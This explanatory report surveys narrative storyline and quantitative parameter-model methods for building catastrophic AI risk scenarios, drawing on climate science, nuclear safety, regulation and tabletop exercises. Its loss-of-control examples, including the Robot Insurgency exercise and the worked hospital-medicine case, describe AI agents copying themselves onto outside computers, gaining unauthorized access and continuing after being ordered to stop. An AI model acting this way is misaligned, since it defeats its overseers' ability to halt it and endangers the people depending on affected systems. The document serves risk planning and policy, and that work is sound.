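# Narrative and quantitative methods for building catastrophic AI risk scenarios

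## What a catastrophic AI risk scenario is and what it is used for

A catastrophic AI risk scenario describes how an AI system could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic or a long power grid failure. It traces the events that lead from a source of danger to the damage. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write these scenarios to decide what to test before a release. Governments and independent researchers write them to decide what to prepare for. Because hardly any of these catastrophes have happened, the writers cannot count past cases and project the rate forward, as a motor insurer does with accidents.

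Planners work around this in two main ways. Some write a storyline, a causally self-consistent account of how events could unfold, without having to assign it a probability. Others build a parameter model, which is a fixed set of equations or a tree of events. Its adjustable quantities, called parameters, determine the size or chance of the harm, and planners vary them until the outcome becomes severe.

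### From hazard to harm

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which also depends on safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. In AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, or something it tends to do, such as misleading the people who test it. Harm is the resulting damage, in deaths, injuries or money. A scenario is a description of a path from the hazard to the harm.

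In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at capability scores, which AI companies publish in large numbers. These scores measure hazard but leave out the people who might use a capability, the targets they would choose and the defences they would face. On their own, the scores therefore can't show how many people would be harmed, or how often.

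Most catastrophic scenarios for AI concern either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a small group with a grievance and little scientific training uses an AI model as a tutor while trying to make a biological weapon, and gets further than it would have with books and a search engine. This increase in the group's ability to cause harm is called uplift. Loss of control means harm from AI systems acting outside human oversight, with no clear way to restore that oversight. For example, a company sets thousands of AI agents to work on its own research. The agents copy themselves onto computers outside the company to finish a task, and the staff find they can no longer stop them all.

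Some cases belong to both kinds, such as a criminal's AI agent that keeps attacking after the criminal has tried to stop it. Some of this is no longer speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, points out that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

### Three questions

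According to Kaplan and Garrick, anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? A scenario answers the first. Write s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, and each scenario yields a triplet (s, p, x). The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each scenario s stands for a family of similar events. For a nuclear reactor, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and "terrorists release a pathogen" covers releases of different pathogens in different cities.

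Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would plan for them in the same way. They preferred to represent risk as a curve. They sorted the scenarios from least to most damaging and added each one's probability to the probabilities of all the worse ones. Plotted against damage, these sums form a falling curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk concern the rare and enormous harms at the far end of that curve, which an average conceals.

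Without the probabilities, the set reduces to pairs (s, x) of a scenario and its consequences, which Kaplan and Garrick offer in a footnote as a formal definition of hazard. A storyline gives roughly one such pair. It describes what happens in detail and the consequences at least approximately, but may not include how likely the scenario is.

No list of scenarios is complete. A critic of early reactor studies said the worrying scenarios were the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability to assign it. They argued that there is always some evidence about that probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet. That evidence gets stronger with years of operation under steady conditions. But the most capable AI systems are new and their makers replace them every few months, so the absence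 of such an event so far is weak evidence about the next systems.

### Uncertain quantities and uncertain structure

Kaplan and Garrick also describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said no. He had left out an event, though his estimates were not wrong, so adjusting them for the dangers he had considered, such as a cut from the metal flap, would not have revealed the snake.

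The same difference applies to AI scenarios. Suppose a model of AI-assisted cybercrime includes the number of attacks attempted per year. This number is an uncertain parameter. Analysts may not know whether it is 50 or 5,000, but they can try both and see what changes. A structural assumption is a choice about which events, actors and links a model or story contains, such as whether to include attacks that an AI system starts with no human behind it, or defenders who also use AI. Trying more values for the model's existing quantities does not test that choice.

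Deep uncertainty is the state in which experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or what outcomes are possible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, classify catastrophic AI risk as deeply uncertain because experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but developers of a general-purpose AI system cannot confidently make such a list because the system operates in open-ended environments.

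Risk researchers disagree about whether to assign probabilities when knowledge is limited, as it is for catastrophic AI risk. *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (Aven, 2010) reports Stirling's view that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is "irrational, unscientific". Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view and took a probability to measure a state of knowledge. In their account, "probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has that a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will give 632 or less. A person can have the same degree of confidence about an event that will happen once or never. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that when data are scarce, there is nothing to use except probability.

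Their argument is strongest where people agree on the list of events but lack a record of how often each occurs. It is weaker when two experts have read the same papers and drawn different event trees. Each tree yields its own probabilities, and averaging them hides the disagreement that a decision-maker most needs to see. In another article from the same year, Aven (2010) defines risk by events, their consequences and the uncertainties about both, without using probability. A planner can meet this definition with a storyline and an honest list of what is unknown.

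### Where the two methods come from

Storylines go back to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the Air Force. In the 1950s, Kahn began to write out how a nuclear war might start, proceed and end. Nobody could estimate the frequency of such a war from experience, and Kahn thought that planners who refused to imagine the sequence of events would plan badly for it. Companies later adopted the technique. The best-known example is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack's planning team described a sharp rise in oil prices before the shock of 1973 so that managers could think through their decisions in advance. Whoever writes a storyline chooses a starting point, introduces an event, and keeps asking what each party would do next, given what it knows and wants, until the harm occurs or somebody prevents it. Climate scientists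 have since made the method more rigorous.

Parameter models come mainly from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward each time a safety system works or fails. The analyst gives every branch a probability and combines them into an overall estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI with a model that multiplies how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm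 follows.

The use of scenarios also comes partly from banking. In 2009 American regulators had the 19 largest bank holding companies estimate their losses in a recession worse than forecasters expected, then worked out which would run short of capital. In a stress test like this, the analyst sets a model's parameters to severe but plausible values to see what results. The regulators did not need to know how likely the recession was. An analyst can therefore use a parameter model, like a storyline, without answering Kaplan and Garrick's second question.

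### Who has to produce scenarios

The European Union's AI Act puts special obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models on the market. Providers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance by other means, and the European Commission was due to start enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

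The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, includes scenarios in two of its measures. Under Measure 2.2, a company that signs will develop "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies, and the company decides how many to write and in what detail. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 3.3, the company then builds on these scenarios to model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, but the chapter does not name any. Its glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is for AI risk.

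A careful storyline could probably satisfy Measure 3.3, because the glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Under Measure 3.4, the company must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can do this in words or numbers, since the chapter's examples include "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", as well as percentages and sums in euros. An author who declines on principle to give any likelihood therefore meets only part of the commitment.

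California's law works from a definition of catastrophe. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of more than $1 billion. Serious injuries count, so an incident without a single death can qualify. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

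- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions limit what a scenario written for California can include. Read literally, they exclude a cyberattack in which criminals closely supervise the model, although the European chapter covers such an attack. They also exclude a thousand small frauds that together cost $1 billion.

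The statute requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. The ten topics that the framework must cover do not mention scenarios, but they include how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Setting such a threshold seems to require some idea of how the capability could lead to the 50 casualties. These duties took effect on January 1, 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

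New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, starting in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Ziosi describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies check their claims. Companies can therefore largely choose between a storyline and a parameter model, and officials and auditors will have to judge the result.

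### What a scenario can be for

Touzet and colleagues say that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. That seems right, but people also want scenarios for other reasons, and the choice of method depends on the reason.

One use of a scenario is to warn people. Readers who have never considered that an AI system might copy itself out of a company's computers need an account in which each step follows from the one before. A probability adds little at that stage, and a dubious one gives them an excuse to stop reading.

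A ministry testing its emergency plan needs to see who calls whom, who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, and how many hours this takes. A storyline with dates and named agencies suits that exercise. If the plan consists of a stock of something, such as hospital beds or spare transformers, a parameter model works better because the ministry needs to know how large an event would exhaust the stock.

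Scenarios also help to set thresholds, the points at which a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic maps out actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is nearing capability thresholds fixed in advance, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A qualitative pathway may be enough for that judgement, but if the threshold is itself a level of risk, a narrative alone can't show whether it has been met. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

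Finally, scenarios are commonly used to rank safeguards. Murray and colleagues point out that a risk model can reveal bottlenecks, which are steps that a whole set of pathways depends on, and can show where further testing would remove the most uncertainty. The estimates need not be accurate for this, since the safeguards would rank in the same order even if every estimate were ten times too high. Leaving a step out of the model does more damage, because any safeguard against that step will appear worthless.

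## How to write a storyline scenario

A storyline has no equations for someone else to rerun, so its readers have to judge whether each event really leads to the next. Groups that write storylines have different habits, but the work generally comes down to seven steps:

1. Fix the question that the storyline has to answer.
2. Choose whether to work forward from today or backward from a harm.
3. List the driving factors, the conditions that could push events one way or another.
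4. Write the causal chain by asking, after each event, what happens next.
5. Check that every actor follows its incentives.
6. Mark the branch points, where events could easily go another way.
7. Ask other people to attack the result.

### What climate scientists mean by a storyline

In *Storylines* (2018), the climate scientists Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues require a storyline's chain of events to be consistent with physics throughout, whether the events have happened or plausibly could. They assign the storyline no prior probability, so they do not call it a prediction. Instead, the writer has to explain which factors drive the events and why each factor is plausible.

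They refuse because they distrust the usual method of running many climate models and reading probabilities off the spread of results. The models share some structural errors, so a dozen that agree may all be wrong. When they disagree, their average can mislead. If one model moves a storm track north and another moves it south, the average shows a weak change that neither produced.

Shepherd and colleagues illustrate the method with a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front arrived on October 8, and two days of northerly winds piled up snow. On October 10 a warm front followed, along with an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of very moist air. Heavy rain fell on melting snow, causing floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel in two valleys. Nobody had forecast the event, because the weather models lacked a small circulation of air inside one valley. This circulation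 left the valley's southeast-facing slopes with more than three times as much rain and snow as the opposite slopes. A storyline of the flood can include the circulation, because the writer can take it from observations.

The same freedom lets a writer combine assumptions that don't all come from one model. To imagine the flood in a warmer climate, the writer can keep the 2011 weather pattern and add moisture, because warmer air carries more of it. Such events will probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. Frozen ground in winter could cause more water to run off into the rivers, but the snow would also be colder and harder to melt, which would reduce the flooding. The writer can describe both effects without knowing which is larger.

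Researchers and water managers used three regional climate simulations to stress test a model of the upper Colorado River's water supply, with and without a legal measure for adapting to the changes. For the "hotter and drier" storyline, they also adjusted the water model for dust on the snow, beetle infestations and wildfires, which came from outside the climate simulations. These assumptions belong together because each is plausible under the conditions the others create. For example, a writer who put burnt forests in a cool, wet future instead of a hot, dry one would have to find another reason for them.

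The Delta Commission, which advised the Dutch government on flood protection, split sea level rise into its components and wrote a plausible account of each under extreme warming. It drew on models, evidence from ancient climates, observations and expert judgement. Because the commission kept the components separate, critics could challenge one without rejecting the rest. Later researchers used a similar breakdown and projected a higher rise, and the Dutch authorities then commissioned a new study of what this would mean for the country's safety.

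Like a climate storyline, an AI storyline can combine different kinds of evidence, such as a test of a model's hacking skill, a clause in a cloud computing contract and the number of days a hospital's medicines last, but it is harder to check. Shepherd and colleagues deal only with the physical side of climate change, where a writer can test each step against the laws of physics. In an AI storyline, nearly every step depends on what people, companies or poorly understood AI systems will do, so the writer has to test many of these steps by checking incentives instead.

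### Choosing the question and the direction

The same imagined event can be used to answer different questions. Curi (October 2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. They want to know how the public and Congress would turn on the industry afterwards, and much of their work is educating members of Congress in advance. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. A storyline for these executives could cover the attack in a paragraph, whereas one for a water company would need to describe the attack and the repairs hour by hour and could leave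 out Congress.

Shepherd and colleagues give four reasons for writing a storyline, and each leads to a different kind of question. One is to make people aware of a risk. Official reports had warned since 1995 that a hurricane could flood New York's subway, and some simulated specific storms. The city's transport planners still opened a new station at the southern tip of Manhattan in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without serious flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. The storylines had more influence on cheap emergency measures. They helped the transit authority decide to remove signal equipment from the tunnels before the storm, which Shepherd and colleagues think may be why most of the subway was running again within a week instead of a month.

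The second reason is to support a decision by starting from a weak point, such as a reservoir or a tunnel, and asking what could overwhelm it. The third is to separate what experts understand well from what they don't. Theory, observations and models all indicate that a warmer atmosphere will be wetter, but projections of how winds will change differ between models. A writer can therefore use the same moisture in every storyline and vary the winds. The fourth is to explore the limits of what is plausible, including events like the Swiss flood that the standard models cannot produce.

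A writer with several candidate questions has to choose among them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those that nobody has prepared for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

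The next choice is whether to work forward or backward in time. Working forward suits a writer who wants to find out where present trends lead. *AI 2027*, a storyline published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, runs from that year to the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Its writers were not aiming for a particular ending. This approach is more informative because the ending can surprise the writer, but the storyline may cover years without reaching the harm that a planner has to prepare for.

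Working backward suits a planner who already knows what needs protecting. The planner starts with the harm and asks what must have happened just before it, and then before that. Shepherd and colleagues favour this direction for compound events, in which several moderate conditions together cause severe damage, as snow followed by warm rain did in Switzerland. The Swiss civil protection office also works from impacts, and writes three storylines of increasing severity for each danger. It can grade their plausibility in words, for example by noting that something similar has happened at least once somewhere in the world. But because the writer knows how the story has to end, they may have people behave implausibly to reach that ending. Reading the finished chain forward from the first event helps to catch this.

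### Listing the driving factors

Many writers choose their driving factors by instinct, but the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose them systematically and published its method. Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG developed a set of AI storylines for policymakers. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because backlash acts mainly through other factors, for example by making a treaty more likely, and job losses because they are mostly a consequence of how capable AI becomes.

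Four of the nine factors concern the technology: agents that reliably do ordinary office tasks, AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold, safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse, and a way to keep AI systems aligned with their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. The other five concern who has the technology and what governments do. They are a narrow American lead over China, one developer at least a year ahead of all others, powerful models that anyone can download, an escalating rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and a binding international safety agreement. CFG treated each factor as a yes-or-no question with a written test. For instance, the agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions take part, including the United States, the EU and China.

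Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined the factors in pairs and threes and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It rejected an arms race without automated AI research, for example, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as urgent enough to start one. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives.

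Going through combinations like this makes writers consider futures they would not otherwise have thought of, and it leaves a record of what they excluded. The exclusions are also structural assumptions, and some are questionable. Unless there was an international agreement, CFG ruled out any future that combined a narrow American lead over China with one developer a year ahead of everyone else, because it thought the two were incompatible. Read literally, its definitions allow both if the leading developer is Chinese. CFG also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, though plausible. The share of bad endings in the set is therefore not a probability, and CFG chose not to give likelihoods.

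The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five storylines (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI. Each begins with a list of assumptions that readers can check against later events. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, investment dries up and progress flattens by late 2026. That has not happened, so readers can see which assumptions failed, set Plateau aside and keep the other four storylines.

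### Asking what happens next

After choosing the factors, the writer works out what happens next. Four members of the AI Futures Project wrote the content of *AI 2027* one period at a time. They began with the months up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Starting over takes a lot of work, but it lets the writer correct earlier events, which often turn out to be wrong once later ones are written.

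In the following sequence, each event leads to the next by changing what somebody wants to do. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to write code and browse the web, because it wants them to speed up its own research. The same training makes them good hackers. It also makes them worth stealing, since a Chinese competitor with a copy could do research almost 50% faster. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal a model only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so China's leaders have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

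AI 2027 puts most of its supporting material in expandable boxes and separate research supplements. This keeps the story readable and lets sceptics go straight to the numbers. The supplements cover when very capable AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve after that, and what goals AI systems might have. The forecasting company FutureSearch made independent forecasts for some of this work.

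The writers also marked where their evidence became weaker. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI accelerating AI research, and they thought that year's events could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. Marking this change, much as climate scientists separate moisture from wind, warns readers that the second half of the story is much less certain than the first, even though it is written just as confidently.

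CFG wrote its storylines year by year, and writers had to explain the absence of any important factor. A story without powerful downloadable models, for instance, needed a reason why nobody had released one. This rule is useful because writers can otherwise easily leave out factors that would undermine the story.

### Checking incentives

A story can flow smoothly from event to event and still depend on somebody acting against their own interests for no reason. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes checking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. For example, if two countries that were racing to develop AI sign a treaty to slow down, each probably still wants to win, so the writer has to explain what stops them from cheating.

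The group devised the test mainly for policy proposals. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible storyline in which it makes things better, and if they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy. Retraining workers who lose their jobs has helped in earlier waves of automation, but in a storyline where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs these people move into and how long it will be before AI and robots can do those too. "Beat China to advanced AI" has a similar problem, because it leaves out what the winner would do during the year or so before China caught up.

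The group also found a mistake in its own work with this test. After *AI 2027*, it began a second storyline, about what the US government should do. In the draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of this technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This made the plot consistent and changed their view of what governments should do first.

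Leaders sometimes act out of pride, anger or ignorance. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors do not always pursue their interests well, but asks writers to make the reason explicit, which seems fair. For example, a president who refuses a good deal because a rival insulted him may be believable, but the story has to include the insult.

Passing the test does not show that a policy is good or a storyline likely. The group compares it to asking a builder for blueprints before awarding a contract, which eliminates unrealistic bids but does not decide the winner. It also lists the method's drawbacks, including the risk that writers become too confident in the one future they have described in detail.

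### Branch points and outside critics

A branch point is an event after which the story could reasonably continue in two or more ways. Almost any event could qualify, so the writer has to be selective. CFG wrote a separate storyline only when the difference would matter for policy, and absorbed smaller variations into existing storylines. In Plateau, the branch point is the result of one last, enormous training run. If it disappoints, investors leave and AI settles into modest, useful products. If it succeeds, another company releases a similar model for anyone to download, people strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Because the two endings share the same opening, readers can easily see what caused them to diverge.

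*AI 2027* originally had one ending, in which the race continues unchecked. The writers later added a more hopeful ending that follows from roughly the same premises. A reader who sees both can ask which decision separates them and who would have to make it.

Outside critics often find branches that the writers missed. CFG's arms race scenario originally led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rival powers might settle into a long, tense standoff instead, and CFG kept both versions as separate endings. CFG consulted 20 experts and deliberately chose people without direct ties to industry. But they included two people who wrote *AI 2027*, and CFG also used that project's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. The two sets of storylines are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it might seem.

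The AI Futures Project got feedback from more than 100 people before it published *AI 2027*, and then offered money for criticism. According to its *About Us* page, it pays $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for persuading it to change its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative storyline. It also encourages critics to ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the head of the company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if progress were slower and China had time to build its own supply of chips.

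Tabletop exercises are a more demanding way to test a storyline. Each participant decides what a company, a government or another party does, so the writer no longer controls everybody. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The game starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The project has run it more than 30 times. *AI 2027* says that about 25 exercises informed the storyline, though *About Us* says "more than a dozen". Cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. Since players try to do well in their own roles, the stories are roughly in equilibrium. But the players take the situation in April 2027 as given, so the exercise can't reveal mistakes in the story up to that point.

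RAND uses shorter exercises to learn how officials would respond to a crisis. In its "Infinite Potential" series, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They need no preparation, and the crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator presents it, the group discusses what to recommend, and then the situation changes, usually for the worse. Some runs end with backcasting, in which the players work backward from the crisis to find out what could have prevented it. Rich Girven of RAND reported in autumn 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since put the total in the hundreds. The series also covers misuse, in a scenario about an AI-generated virus described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

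Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, the loss-of-control scenario in *Infinite Potential* (2025), four times that year. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack with no human in control, and that these agents are spreading through computer systems around the world.

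The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a fight in the western Pacific. If AI agents had acted on their own, the players wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. The government could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. In all four runs the players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones were at risk or whether the government could switch them off.

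These findings are useful for writing a storyline because they identify decisions that a plot might otherwise skip. But only seven of the 50 players were current or former senior officials of the kind they portrayed, and in one run most were junior analysts. The exercises also provide no evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack, because the attack by AI agents was a premise of the players' briefing.

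Another scenario, from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), confronted players with a $200 billion Chinese programme to build, within a year, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. An American company then claimed to have built AGI first and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. The same news led to opposite recommendations depending on what players already believed, so a writer who gives a government only one possible reaction has probably missed a branch point.

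### Drawing the chain instead

Parts of a storyline scenario can be set out without prose. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) reduces each scenario to a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. The paper covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states.

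For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Businesses adopt it widely, people lose their jobs and can't afford basic needs, and eventually they lose their say over their own lives. The chart shows where safeguards could go. Few people would want to block useful AI at the start of this chain, so most safeguards have to come later, in how society adopts the technology and supports those who lose work. For sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent system kills everyone, Chin puts almost all the safeguards at the start, because little would help once such a system existed.

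Flowcharts are quick to draw and compare, and an analyst can later attach probabilities to the arrows, but they also make it easy to skip difficulties. In Chin's sudden case, the event is that the AI "creates bioweapons and build drones". Chin took the pathway from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers may find it unrealistic. A prose writer would have to explain where the drones came from, who supplied the parts and why nobody noticed. Chin also draws only one pathway for each risk and gives no probabilities. A sensible compromise is to sketch the chart first, to see whether the events connect at all, and then write out in prose the links that look weakest.

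### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether it needs the legal power to disconnect AI agents that their owners can no longer stop. The steps would be the same for a real case.

The ministry knows what harm it fears, so its planner works backward from that harm. Hospitals in one region run out of certain medicines, and dozens of patients become seriously ill. For that to happen, the electronic medicine-ordering system must fail for longer than the hospitals' stocks last, say six days. Engineers could normally restore it within hours, so something must keep undoing their repairs. AI agents could do this if they still had access to the system and were running on computers that nobody had switched off.

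The planner then lists the driving factors: how much the agents may do without approval, who pays for their computers, whether anyone can tell those computers apart from others, how long the medicines last, and who has the authority to disconnect what. Told forward, the first draft goes like this:

- **Day 1.** An AI company's agents are updating the ordering system for the supplier that runs it. The company is about to close their data centre for repairs. To finish the job, some of the agents start copies of themselves on computers that they rent from a cloud provider through the company's account.
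- **Day 3.** The update has a fault, and ordering stops. The supplier's engineers restore the old version. The copies, which still have the task of installing the new one, put it back.
- **Day 4.** The company discovers the copies and orders all its agents to stop. Those in its own data centre do, but the copies continue.
- **Day 9.** The hospitals run out of medicines.

Each event follows from the last, but the incentive check reveals a problem between Day 4 and Day 9. The company has furious customers, expects lawsuits, and knows that its own account pays for the copies' computers. Closing the account would stop every copy within an hour, and the draft doesn't explain why the company would wait five days.

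The planner can explain the delay more convincingly by changing what happened before Day 1 than by making the managers incompetent. Some months earlier, the company moved all its customers' services to the same cloud account to get a discount. Closing the account now would also cut off several hundred other customers, including a bank and two ambulance services. So the company tries to find the copies one at a time, while those that remain keep starting new ones. The ministry also learns, without having asked, that a rule requiring companies to keep their agents' computers separate from their customers' services might prevent the whole crisis.

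The scenario branches on Day 6. Until then, all the copies run on the company's account, and the company can still stop them if it accepts a serious outage for its other customers. After that, some copies also run on a customer's account, and nobody knows how many there are. One branch ends in an expensive day for the company and its customers, and the other ends in loss of control.

Finally, the planner shows the draft to an engineer at the supplier, who asks why the supplier doesn't just revoke the agents' access to the ordering system, which the draft doesn't explain. The planner could add that the supplier has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it, but this would be the second convenient decision in the plot, after the shared account. Without that addition, the harm ends on about Day 4, and the ministry next has to find out whether the real supplier could cut off the agents on a weekend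 without the AI company's help.

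## How to build a parameter model and stress-test it

A ministry that knows how its hospitals could run out of medicines will soon want to know how often this might happen and how many patients it would harm. A storyline rarely provides these estimates because it follows one chain of events. A parameter model can provide them, but only after an analyst has decided which quantities matter and how they combine.

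### The risk equation

For misuse, Murray and colleagues build their models from four factors:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Expected harm is the average over many years with the same conditions, so harm in any single year could be much higher or lower. In the model, an attempt causes damage only if every step succeeds. The analyst therefore estimates how likely each step is to succeed once the earlier ones have, then multiplies these estimates to get the probability that the whole attempt succeeds.

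In an invented example of digital extortion, criminals break into an organisation's computers and demand money. Twenty groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps: getting into the network, reaching the important files, and locking them before anyone intervenes. The steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and each successful attempt costs the victim $2 million.

20 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) × $2 million = $16 million a year

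In an average year, eight of the 200 attempts (4%) succeed. Doubling any one of the six numbers doubles the harm to $32 million. The model therefore gives the same harm for twice as many criminals as for a final step that works twice as often, although a government would respond to them quite differently. Small errors also multiply. If all six numbers are really twice as high as the analyst thought, the harm is 2⁶ = 64 times higher, or $1.02 billion.

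### From a scenario to an estimate in six steps

Murray and colleagues go through six steps to find such numbers, and they have tested the method mainly on cybercrime.

They first chose which scenarios to model. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possibilities, far too many to model, so they dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military network, and preferred attacks with a historical record. They also looked for attacks in which AI would make criminals more skilled, let them attack more often, or make something new possible. They acknowledge that their selection favours familiar kinds of attack, but think this bias may be acceptable because their estimates cover only the next 12 months.

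The second step is to break each scenario into parameters. Splitting an attack into many small steps makes each one easier to think about. But an expert who knows how often state hackers get into company networks may have no idea how often each technique works. Experts asked about narrow steps may also picture different attacks, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert could estimate every part, and they stop where data exist on a step's result but not on how attackers achieved it.

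Some steps can happen in more than one way. If criminals can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw, and each way works with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51, assuming the two are independent.

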